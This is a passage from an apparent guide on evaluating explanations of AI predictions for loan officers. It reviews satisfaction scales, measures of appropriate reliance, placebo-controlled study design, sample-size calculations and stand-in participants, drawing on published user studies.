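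One item on the explanation goodness checklist is that the explanation is "satisfying", but a researcher who ticks it has not shown that a loan officer would be satisfied. *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, XAITK's guide to using it, says that data on the checklist's reliability would still be useful.

Hoffman and colleagues checked the satisfaction scale in several ways. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each draft statement was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped one, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answered the different statements, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Finally, eight students and junior researchers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control.

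The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant by the usual cutoff. The 42.75 is also puzzling, because eight statements rated up to 5 can total at most 40, so the volunteers presumably used another version of the scale. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, which seems generous. Most of the 35 judges were computer scientists, engineers or other researchers, so a scale meant for users is based largely on the opinions of people who develop AI.

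A high Cronbach's alpha does not show that a questionnaire measures the quality it is meant to measure, because readers may answer every statement from one general impression. For example, an officer may give low marks for "detail" because they dislike the screen. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that ratings of qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust mostly rose and fell together across 30 scenarios.

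*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) introduces the System Causability Scale, which adapts a popular questionnaire about software usability. Users rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5, including that they understood the explanations in the context of their work, could change the level of detail and found no inconsistencies. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1, and neutral ratings throughout give 0.6.

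Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale with one doctor, who gave a score of 0.86 to a tool for estimating heart disease risk. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025) validated an Italian version in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*. They removed the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, because it scored too low on an index of relevance. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) describes the original scale as designed more for brevity than validity, and offers a way to measure how well people understand each feature. Such a measure could show that officers don't know what "O_Returned" means.

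One statement in the System Causability Scale is that the explanations helped the user to understand causality. This is a problem when the scale is used to evaluate feature attributions such as SHAP values, which don't show causes. An officer who strongly agrees has probably misread the list of values, yet the answer raises the score.

Technology acceptance scales come from research on office software. In 1989 Fred Davis published two widely used scales, one with six statements about usefulness (for example, that the system would let people finish their work faster) and one with six about ease of use. He tested them with 152 users of four programs. Both scores were related to how much people said they used a program or expected to use it, and the relationship was stronger for usefulness.

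These scales are a reasonable way to find out whether officers would open an optional explanation. They are less informative if the bank shows the explanation on every application. People may also be happy to use an explanation that misleads them.

### Better liked, but worse with the AI's mistakes

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that good, satisfying explanations help people form an accurate picture of the AI, which in turn helps them trust it appropriately and perform well. If that were generally true, a bank could ask its officers only whether they like the explanation, which is the easiest question to ask.

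In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this with photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw 12 photographs with each kind.

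In one experiment, 183 people were told each plate's true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide, a common simplified task often called a proxy task. In the other, 102 people had to judge the plates for themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
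| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the food** | | |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the food preferred and trusted the list of ingredients, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it than with the other explanation. People who predicted what the AI would do preferred the other explanation. It happened to be the better one for catching mistakes, but their own results could not have shown this, because they predicted equally accurately with both.

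The prediction task was only partly misleading. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment, and the gap appeared only when the AI was wrong. That gap matters to a bank because catching the AI's mistakes is a main reason to keep an officer involved. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest the reason is effort, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI but can judge a plate of food without reading the explanation. When 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made these participants read them more carefully. Rizzi and colleagues also asked their participants to think aloud, so analysts at their own desks may read the same plots less closely.

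The participants got 46% right on their own, 68% with recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. Anyone who had agreed with the AI every time would have got 75%, so the higher score with explanations does not by itself show that the explanations succeeded.

Shymanski and colleagues found a similar gap between liking and learning. They gave 189 people practice in choosing the best age to claim US Social Security payments. After each problem, one group received a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A second group received an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group received none. Everyone then took a test without help.

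The average error in the test was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. People given useful explanations and people given empty ones were about equally satisfied with the AI that had explained the answers. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their average error.

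Participants who did better on the test were also more satisfied with the practice, whichever explanation they had received. They filled in the questionnaire after seeing their results, so some may have been rating their own success. A bank could avoid this by asking officers for their ratings before telling them how they did.

Even asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for observing whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

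Ratings of fidelity have the same limitation. In *How well can a large language model explain business processes*, Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024) gave a language model extra information about a process before it wrote explanations. Readers rated the resulting explanations as more faithful but harder to interpret. Fahland and colleagues state that they measured perceptions, which cannot replace a computed test.

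### Following the AI when it is right

A trustworthy-looking explanation can lead officers to accept good advice and bad advice alike. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people make a decision, see the advice and then decide again. They calculate two rates:

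relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions that the person corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Suppose an officer called Anna judges whether applications will be cancelled. In 20 cases, she is wrong at first and the AI is right, and she switches to the right answer in 12. In another 10, she is right at first and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4. Her relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6 and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4. She gains 12 correct decisions and loses 6, for a net gain of 6.

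Anna shows no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad. She switched to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where it was right (60%) and in 6 of the 10 where it was wrong (also 60%). Switching at random 60% of the time would be expected to do equally well. Her modest gain came only from the AI being right in most of their disagreements.

The two rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference. Agreement with the AI, a simpler measure, includes them. Suppose the test has 70 more applications on which the officer and the AI give the same answer, 60 of them correctly, and the officer keeps that answer. Two colleagues, Ben and Carla, start with the same answers as Anna:

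| Officer | Corrected, out of 20 | Held firm, out of 10 | Agreement with the AI | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12 | 4 | 88% | 76% |
| Ben | 18 | 10 | 88% | 88% |
| Carla | 8 | 0 | 88% | 68% |

All three would have got 70% right without the AI. They agree with it equally often, but Ben has learned when to follow it, while Carla would have done better to ignore it. An officer who always followed the AI would agree 100% of the time and get 80% right, which is better than Anna. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results better than either the person or the AI would achieve alone, and only Ben meets that standard.

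In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, though the statistical significance was borderline. Relative self-reliance hardly changed, going from 72% to 69%.

Without highlights, people switched about 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. With highlights, the figures were 39% and 31%. The explanations may have helped people distinguish good advice from bad, but only a little. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a questionnaire would not have shown even this small difference.

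*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a single total can mislead. In its experiment, explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at overruling wrong advice. They overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. This raises the share of appropriate decisions when the AI is usually right, but would lower it if the AI were usually wrong.

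Reporting only one of the two rates is just as risky. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In the food experiment, examples helped people catch the AI's mistakes, though they were compared with a list of ingredients. An explanation's effect on reliance therefore can't be predicted from its style alone.

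Asking for a first decision can affect the final one. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to decide before seeing the AI's answer made more accurate final decisions than people in other arrangements. If the bank's screen normally shows the prediction straight away, a two-step test may make its officers look more careful than they will be at work. But without a first decision, nobody can calculate either rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used two or more steps.

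Calculating either rate also requires a right answer to compare with. An officer's forecast can be checked against the log, which records whether the application was cancelled. The decision whether to call is harder to check, because the log has no record of what would have happened if the officer had called. The bank could compare the officer's choice with the judgement of experienced colleagues, or compare the outcomes of applications in actual use.

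### What else counts at work

Two explanations can lead to the same number of errors with different consequences. Suppose officers make ten mistakes per 100 applications with either. With one explanation, they make nine needless calls and lose one loan that a call would have saved. With the other, they make one needless call and lose nine loans. A needless call takes five minutes, so the bank should prefer the first explanation, but both have the same accuracy score. The bank should decide how serious each type of error is before it sees the results.

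Time per case should be measured from when an officer opens the application to when they make the decision, including time spent reading the explanation. An extra 90 seconds on each of 40 applications adds an hour to the day. Faster decisions are not always better, because officers also save time when they stop reading and accept whatever the AI recommends. Decision time is therefore easier to interpret alongside the two reliance rates.

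The NASA Task Load Index is a common workload questionnaire, and Rong and colleagues list it among the measures used in user studies. It asks people to rate mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Workload can affect reliance as well as comfort. In the prediction task, participants found the ingredient list more demanding than the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who judged the food avoided this effort by accepting the AI's answer. If they are right, an explanation that is tiring to read could lead to more blind agreement than a simpler one.

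An officer may also have to justify a decision to an applicant. In a test, the officer could explain a decision in two or three sentences to someone playing the applicant, and a colleague could check the reasons against the file. "The system gave you 0.70" would fail, but "We have no payslip from you for March" would pass if it were true and had influenced the decision.

Skill takes longer to measure. The bank could ask officers to judge, without the AI, 20 closed applications before it introduces the system and a comparable set six months later. Shymanski and colleagues did a shorter version of this by removing the explanations for the test. Relative self-reliance would not reveal a decline in skill, because it counts only cases where the officer was right at first. An officer whose own judgement got worse would have fewer such cases but could still keep their initial answer in 40% of them.

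### Matching the measure to the claim

In each test, a bank needs only the measures that fit what it wants to claim. To claim that the explanation "supports decisions", for example, it needs evidence about decisions.

| Claim | Suitable measure | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Officers like the explanation | Satisfaction scale completed by officers | Goodness checklist completed by researchers |
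| Officers will choose to use it | How often they open it; before launch, an acceptance scale | Approval from their managers |
| Officers understand it | Questions with right and wrong answers | "I understand how this works" |
| It describes the model truthfully | A computed test of fidelity | Ratings of how faithful it seems |
| Officers know when to overrule the AI | Both reliance rates, compared with each other | Trust ratings or agreement with the AI |
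| Officers decide better | Correct decisions and the severity of errors | Correct predictions of what the model will do |
| It saves time | Time per case, together with errors | Officers' impression of speed |
| Officers can justify decisions | Reasons that a colleague has checked against the file | Officers' confidence in their reasons |
| Officers keep their skills | Repeated tests without the AI | Good results while the AI is available |

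The bank can credit the explanation with better or faster decisions only if it also knows how officers do when they see the same prediction without it. In the food experiment, the gain from explanations would have looked like 28 percentage points instead of six if explained recommendations had been compared with no AI.

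## How should a study with process workers be run?

A bank can learn very little from a badly designed study, even if its own loan officers take part. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that include user studies. They found that most of the studies are hard to reproduce, don't discuss their limitations, and lack a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. Most also represent real users and settings poorly. The 607 papers are nearly five times the 128 with human tests that Suh and colleagues found. The two teams searched differently, but the gap is another reason to treat the 0.7% figure as a minimum.

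Other reviews measure how common some of these faults are. According to *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), 82.5% of peer-reviewed papers with user studies gave no reason for their sample size. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of these, 65 were experiments, two were interviews, and only one was a work sample, in which people do part of a job. In about half of the publications, the user study was an add-on to a technical innovation, which may partly explain why the studies were rushed.

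Reporting is often poor too. Studies with medical practitioners frequently omit what the screen looked like, where the study took place and what the participants earned, according to *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*. Without these details, another organization could not repeat the study. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) recommends standard reporting guidelines.

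### Start with a claim that could be wrong

Before choosing any applications, the bank should write down what it expects to find. It might write, "Loan officers who see the explanation as well as the prediction judge more accurately which applications will be cancelled than officers who see only the prediction." This states who reads the explanation, what they judge and who they are compared with. The bank can check the officers' judgements against the log, which records which applications were cancelled.

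The bank should also describe how the explanation is supposed to help. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* argues that anyone who proposes a new explanation method should specify a task it improves and a model of how people will use it. In the loan example, an officer might read that missing documents raise the prediction, see in the file that the customer promised to send them today, and conclude that the risk is lower than 0.70. If nobody at the bank can describe a use like this, the explanation probably isn't ready for a study.

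### Choosing the applications

Closed applications are the easiest to start with. The bank can draw them at random from the log and show each one only up to the point when an officer would normally see the prediction. It should leave out applications that a participant handled, because the participant may remember how they ended.

The study needs to include some wrong predictions to show whether officers catch the AI's mistakes. If the model is right 80% of the time, an officer who judges ten random applications will see only about two mistakes. The bank could include more, but then it has to adjust the officer's overall score to match the model's usual error rate. Suppose an officer judges 20 applications that the model got right and 20 that it got wrong, and answers 85% of the first group and 40% of the second correctly. The officer's test score is 62.5%, but the adjusted score is 0.8 ×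 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%.

This correction assumes that the officers behave as they would at work. Officers who see the AI fail half the time may stop trusting it, and weighting cannot correct for that. Raising the share of mistakes from 20% to 30% is a safer compromise.

The study also needs many different applications. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave participants ten tasks and found that differences in difficulty between tasks were larger than nearly every other effect in the analysis. With only ten applications, a bank could credit the explanation for good results that came from an easy set. It should use several dozen and rotate them, so that each application appears equally often with and without the explanation.

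### Four versions of the screen

A full study compares four versions of the screen. In this invented example, the last column is the share of applications that officers judge correctly:

| Version | What it adds to the version above | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 62% |
| Prediction only | The number 0.70 | 70% |
| Prediction with a placebo explanation | Some text that looks like a reason | 73% |
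| Prediction with the real explanation | Information about the model | 80% |

The content of the explanation accounts for 7 of the 18 percentage points gained between the first and last versions. Researchers who compared only those two versions might attribute the whole gain to the explanation.

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from a psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, published in 1978, in which a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let them go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes the results for a small request of five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, compared with 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

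Eiband and colleagues tried placebo explanations in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with an IT background, in three groups of ten, chose meals for an imagined mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without an explanation chose it, but four people did in the placebo group and four in the group with a real explanation. Trust ratings were also similar in the latter two groups. Eiband and colleagues suggest using placebos as a baseline so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one at all.

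With groups of ten, a difference between none and four could be due to chance. The placebo also included a promise that people would reach the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, which could persuade someone to choose the salad. A bank's placebo should therefore not praise the prediction. It could read "The system calculated this figure from the details of the application and from past applications", if the officers already know this.

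Researchers have built placebos in at least three ways:

- **Restating what the reader knows.** In an experiment with chess puzzles, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used "This move is the most advantageous" as a placebo. The real explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".
- **Random numbers.** Dinu and colleagues drew bar charts with random weights.
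- **An explanation of another case.** Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used this method with language models as readers.

The last two keep the format of the real explanation, but they can be false. A loan officer who reads that documents are missing but finds them in the file will reasonably start to doubt the system. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image recognition system when its explanations made little sense to them. A bad enough placebo could therefore make any real explanation look helpful. Shymanski and colleagues reject random and false explanations as a baseline in their later experiment on Social Security, and rejecting them is probably right for the loan officers.

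Testing random explanations can reveal a flaw in the study itself. Dinu and colleagues asked 796 crowd workers to use explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices to choose the more accurate model. When the explanations used random weights, people should have been right half the time, but in the version with extra, often empty features they were right 60.2% of the time. The screen also displayed an error for each model, and picking the model with the lower error gave the right answer in six of the ten tasks. Dinu and colleagues suspect that many people did this, although the instructions warned against it. People shown SHAP explanations in this version were right 69.5% of the time, 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than people shown random weights.

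For a feature attribution, the bank could also show the same three facts about the application without the weights. This still directs the officer's attention to particular facts, so it isn't a true placebo. But if officers do just as well with it, the bank doesn't need SHAP on that screen.

### Practice, answers and analysis

Officers need some practice before the bank measures anything, or the study will mostly measure how confusing a new screen is. Baer and colleagues checked that participants had understood the instructions before letting them practise with feedback. The bank could do the same, using closed applications for practice and telling officers how each one ended. Every group should practise for the same amount of time, including the officers who work without the AI.

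Some officers will fail the comprehension questions. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) had 335 participants, all recruited online, and excluded another 165 people who failed the screening. Excluding them is reasonable in research on how people reason with an explanation they understand. The bank will give the screen to all of its officers, so it should retrain those who fail the questions and keep them in the results.

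A trial run with two or three officers can reveal mistakes in the design. In the pilot for their chess study, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus for each puzzle a participant solved without an error. Participants who had already made a mistake no longer had a reason to try, so the researchers reduced the bonus by 20% for each mistake instead.

In the main study, officers record a judgement before they see the AI's output and another afterwards, so researchers can calculate both reliance rates. Officers in the group without AI can review their first answer instead, so that everyone gets a second look.

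The bank should decide how to analyse the answers before collecting them. Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan in advance, and later published their data and analysis code. Without a plan, the bank could easily measure many things and report only the one that worked. If an explanation had no effect on any of nine unrelated measures, the chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

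The plan should also specify the smallest improvement worth having. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two screens are equally good, because the study may have been too small. In the Social Security experiment, for example, Shymanski and colleagues set a margin of half a year for the average error, and could then show that people given placebos and people given no explanation performed equivalently within it.

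Scores don't show why an explanation worked or failed, so the bank should also ask some officers to think aloud. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Bin Rawshan and colleagues listened to 20 students predict an AI's answers using explanations that gave each feature's importance. One student looked only at which feature had the larger importance score and ignored the features' values. Another gave up on the explanation because following it had sometimes led to wrong answers. Thinking aloud may make people read more carefully, so these sessions should be separate from the ones that produce the scores.

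### How many loan officers?

Suppose officers judge 70% of applications correctly with the prediction alone, and the bank wants to be able to detect a rise to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These two choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

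If each officer judges ten applications, 29 officers per group may seem to be enough. But the formula assumes that the decisions are independent, and ten decisions by one officer are not, because some officers are better than others. If the correlation between decisions by the same officer is 0.1, the bank has to multiply the number of decisions by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This makes 551 decisions, or 56 officers per group. A study of all four screens would need 224 officers. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and at 0.2 each group would need 82 officers.

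Giving each officer more applications reduces the number of officers needed, but only up to a point. The bank would need 38 officers per group if each judged 30 applications, and 32 if each judged 100. It would need at least 29 however many applications each judged, because collecting more decisions from the same officers doesn't make them more representative of officers in general.

### What a team of fifteen can do

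Many departments have far fewer than 112 loan officers, the number needed to compare just two screens. A team of 15 split into two groups, with each officer judging ten applications, would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to about 93%.

A crossover design makes much better use of a small team. Every officer judges some applications with the explanation and others without it, so the bank compares each officer with themselves, and lasting differences in skill cancel out. In the example, about 290 × 0.9 = 261 decisions with each screen would be enough. Fifteen officers could reach this if each judged 18 applications per screen, or 36 in total, though a few more would be wise with such a small team. This assumes that the explanation helps all the officers about equally. If it helps some and confuses others, the bank needs more officers.

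The main danger is that officers remember what they learned from the explanation after it is removed, which can make it look less useful than it is. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people who had practised with explanations generally did better than people who had never had any, even after the explanations were gone. An officer who learns from the explanation that calls about missing papers are a good sign will still know this without it. Half the team should start with the explanation and half without it, and the bank should check whether the order made a difference. The bank could also leave out some of the four screens. To decide whether to switch the explanation on, it can compare the prediction alone with the prediction plus explanation. A placebo is more useful for finding out why the explanation works.

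Several banks could also run the same study and combine their results. Eight teams of 15 would be enough for two separate groups. Each bank should assign its own officers to the groups at random, because if one bank used the explanation and another didn't, nobody could distinguish the effect of the explanation from differences between the banks.

A small team is large enough for a qualitative study. If one officer in five would misread a chart, the chance that at least one of 15 will misread it is about 96%. With eight officers, the chance is still 83%. Such a study can't establish how common the problem is, but the bank doesn't need to know that to correct a misleading label.

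A study's conclusions should be limited to the team that took part, whatever its size. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* recommends replacing sentences such as "People prefer item-centric…explanations" with ones about what the participants preferred. For example, "The 15 officers judged more applications correctly with the explanation" is better than "The explanation improves decisions".

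### Studying people at their workplace

A loan officer may not feel free to refuse when a manager asks for volunteers, so someone outside the department should recruit participants. Managers should not learn who took part or how each person scored. Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a team of 15, where colleagues may recognise an officer from one quoted remark. Officers should be able to withdraw their answers until the analysis begins, and should take part during paid hours with a lighter caseload. If only enthusiasts volunteer, the results may not apply to their colleagues.

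Using a placebo also means showing staff explanations that don't inform them. The bank can tell officers beforehand that some explanations may be uninformative, without saying which, and reveal the details afterwards.

Time pressure can change the result. An officer with ten quiet minutes may study an explanation that they would skip during a normal day. The bank can look up how long its officers usually spend on an application, use that as the time limit in the study, and perhaps interrupt them occasionally.

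The novelty of a screen may attract extra attention or slow people down. Expectations also matter, as the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence describes in *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems because they had no placebo control. The bank could repeat its measurements after one, four and twelve weeks. If the benefit is gone by the twelfth week, the officers may have stopped reading the explanation.

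### Closed files or live applications?

The more realistic a study is, the less the bank can control and the more harm it can do.

| Setting | Main advantage | Main weakness | Risk to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented applications | The researcher controls every detail | Officers can use little of their experience | None |
| Closed applications | Real files with known outcomes | Nobody to call, and nothing at stake | Only to their privacy |
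| Live applications, with the AI shown after the officer has acted | Normal workload and current knowledge | Officers can only say what they would have done | Very small |
| Live applications, with the AI shown before | Effects on real calls and loans | Few controls, and a long wait for outcomes | Real |

For most banks, closed applications are the best place to start. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes how researchers working with the fraud detection company Feedzai had past transactions with known outcomes and professional fraud analysts to judge them. They could therefore test explanations on the intended readers without putting customers' money at risk.

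However, only live work can show whether an explanation still helps when the officer can phone the applicant. The officer may learn more in a two-minute call than any explanation contains, and an explanation that helped with a closed file may then add nothing.

In a live study, a wrong prediction could lose an applicant a loan, for example if the model gives a 0.10 chance of cancellation and the officer skips the usual call. A simple safeguard is to let the AI add calls but never remove any, so that a wrong prediction only takes up five minutes of an officer's time. The bank should also decide in advance when to stop the study, for example if cancellations rise by a certain amount. It should use placebos and deliberately wrong predictions only in studies with closed or invented applications.

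### When officers are scarce

Developers sometimes stand in for loan officers in a study, and students, crowd workers, retired staff and computer programs can too. How well each substitute works depends on what the bank wants to find out.

Students are usually easy to recruit and can spot a chart that is confusing, but most know nothing about processing loans. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose students and online participants to keep prior knowledge out of the results, whereas the bank wants the results to reflect knowledge of loan processing.

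Crowd workers have the same limitation, and some don't pay attention. Even after the screening, 14.2% of the 335 participants in the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues were best described by a model of random answering. Recruiting people who report relevant experience may not help much. Shymanski and colleagues asked their chess players to rate themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, and found no evidence that these ratings were related to performance. A short test of job knowledge would be a better filter than a question about work history. Lay people's subjective ratings may also be less informative than their answers. In their Social Security paper, Shymanski and colleagues mention evidence that such ratings mean more when they come from experts in the task.

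Retired loan officers are probably the best human substitutes. They are familiar with loan applications, and they may criticise the system more openly because a former employer has less power over them. But they may remember rules that have since changed, and they no longer have a backlog of other files to work through.

#### Simulated readers

CoAX, built by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, simulates how people read feature attributions. Each virtual reader remembers earlier examples, gradually forgets them, and follows a strategy the researchers had observed in students, such as adding up the bars for and against an answer. The researchers compared these virtual readers with the 335 people, who predicted an AI's answers about wine, forests or incomes. The average scores of the two groups had a correlation of 0.988, and on the income data the simulation ranked combinations of explanation and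 strategy as people did, within the margin of uncertainty.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had fitted the virtual readers to the same people's answers. A harder test would be to predict how people will do with an explanation that wasn't used in the fitting. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend CoAX only for forming and exploring hypotheses, and warn that conclusive claims still require real user studies. They also say its strategies should come from studies of the intended users, because developers may not think like them.

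Bin Rawshan and colleagues also describe a simpler approach by Chen and colleagues, who trained a program on the information in the explanations without using any human answers. Its results agreed with people's decisions to some extent. Such a program could be useful for filtering explanations. If it can't derive the answer from an explanation, an officer probably can't either, at least without other knowledge. Even when it can, an officer may still overlook the information it used.

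#### Language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of non-expert readers. The models received predictions of a household's electricity use, some with a plain-language explanation, and did five tasks, such as estimating how far off a prediction was. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any task. In the estimation task, the models were right 39.2% of the time with the text and 41.7% with the same data but no text. The explanations raised the models' stated confidence, but results with a placebo text suggested that the presence of text caused this, regardless of its content. When the input was unlike the training data, the explanations also seemed to make the models worse at flagging unreliable predictions.

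The pattern resembles some findings about people, but Lukassen and colleagues gave the tasks only to two language models, so it is evidence about those models. All 2,730 judgements in the study came from these two readers, so they are not a large sample of readers. Similarly, a bank could not substitute 551 answers from one model for the answers of 56 officers.

Direct comparisons with people are more useful. Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Bona and colleagues in which language models reached the same conclusions as people about broad qualities of explanations, but were weaker at checking numbers. Today's models aren't necessarily better stand-ins for people, even though they are much more capable than GPT-4o. A model that reads every word and never confuses a SHAP value with a probability wouldn't reveal the mistakes that a tired officer makes. Language models are therefore most useful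 before the study, for example to find ambiguous questions.

### Checking a stand-in

To check a stand-in, a bank can give the same explanations to a small group of officers and compare the rankings. It can check its developers the same way.

A small group can only confirm large differences. Suppose eight officers each judge ten applications with each of two explanations, and the correlation between decisions by the same officer is again 0.1. If the better explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it will come out ahead about 94% of the time. If it raises accuracy only to 73%, that falls to about 67%, which isn't much better than the 50% expected by chance. So when officers and stand-ins disagree about two explanations of nearly equal quality, the cause may be the small number of officers rather than the use of stand-ins.

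The bank should include very different explanations, such as a placebo and a SHAP list with every plus and minus sign reversed. If the reversed list misleads the officers but has no effect on crowd workers, the crowd workers probably aren't using the explanation. The bank could also compare the mistakes each group makes, since two groups can arrive at the same ranking for different reasons.

The check applies only to what the bank measured. Even if retired and current officers rank explanations the same way for clarity, different explanations may help each group catch the most AI mistakes. Stand-ins who pass the check with feature attributions would need another one for counterfactuals, which readers can misunderstand in other ways.

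## What have user studies of process predictions found?

User studies of process predictions have so far been simpler than the one a bank could run with its own loan officers. The three that report the most detailed results had 20, 179 and 49 participants. They tested whether people could read an explanation, whether it changed their decisions, and how good they thought it was. None of the three selected participants for their role in carrying out the process.

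### Reading a cost dashboard

In *An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics*, Galanti, de Leoni and colleagues (2022) added SHAP explanations to IBM Process Mining, a commercial program, and tested them on a bank's process for closing customer accounts. The program predicts the total cost of each running case. Clicking on a case opens a chart of its features, labelled "influencers", with their SHAP values in euros. Another chart averages these values over all running cases.

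Of the 20 participants, five were students in data science or a related field, 13 worked for an international IT services company, and two did both. All knew something about process mining (the analysis of event logs) and 18 had used tools for it, but none had used this part of the program. They watched an eight-minute video, completed 18 tasks, rated the difficulty of each task and filled in two questionnaires.

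The average score was 0.86 out of 1, with half a point for a partly correct answer. Galanti and colleagues conclude that process analysts can generally understand the explanations. The scores for single tasks suggest a narrower conclusion:

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Read the current cost of a case | 1.00 |
| Name the strongest influencer in a case | 0.95 |
| Name the most frequent influencer across all cases | 0.70 |
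| Say what the column comparing the expected cost with the average represents | 0.70 |
| Explain the bar labelled "Current Cost > 18.82" | 0.58 |

Four of the 18 tasks were about what a figure, column or bar meant. Participants averaged about 0.7 on these and 0.9 on the other 14, most of which required them to find something on the screen.

Participants also rated interpreting the "Current Cost" bar as the most difficult task, at 3.55 out of 5. The bar shows how the money already spent on a case affects the prediction of its total cost, and one participant could not understand how a cost could influence a cost. The developers had added this feature, which is not in the original log, to make the predictions more accurate. Galanti and colleagues plan to show such features separately and add a note on what they mean.

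Six people failed to name the most frequent influencer, which the chart marks with a darker colour. Five of them had never used IBM Process Mining, where darker colours mean "more frequent" throughout. A bank clerk new to the dashboard would probably have the same trouble.

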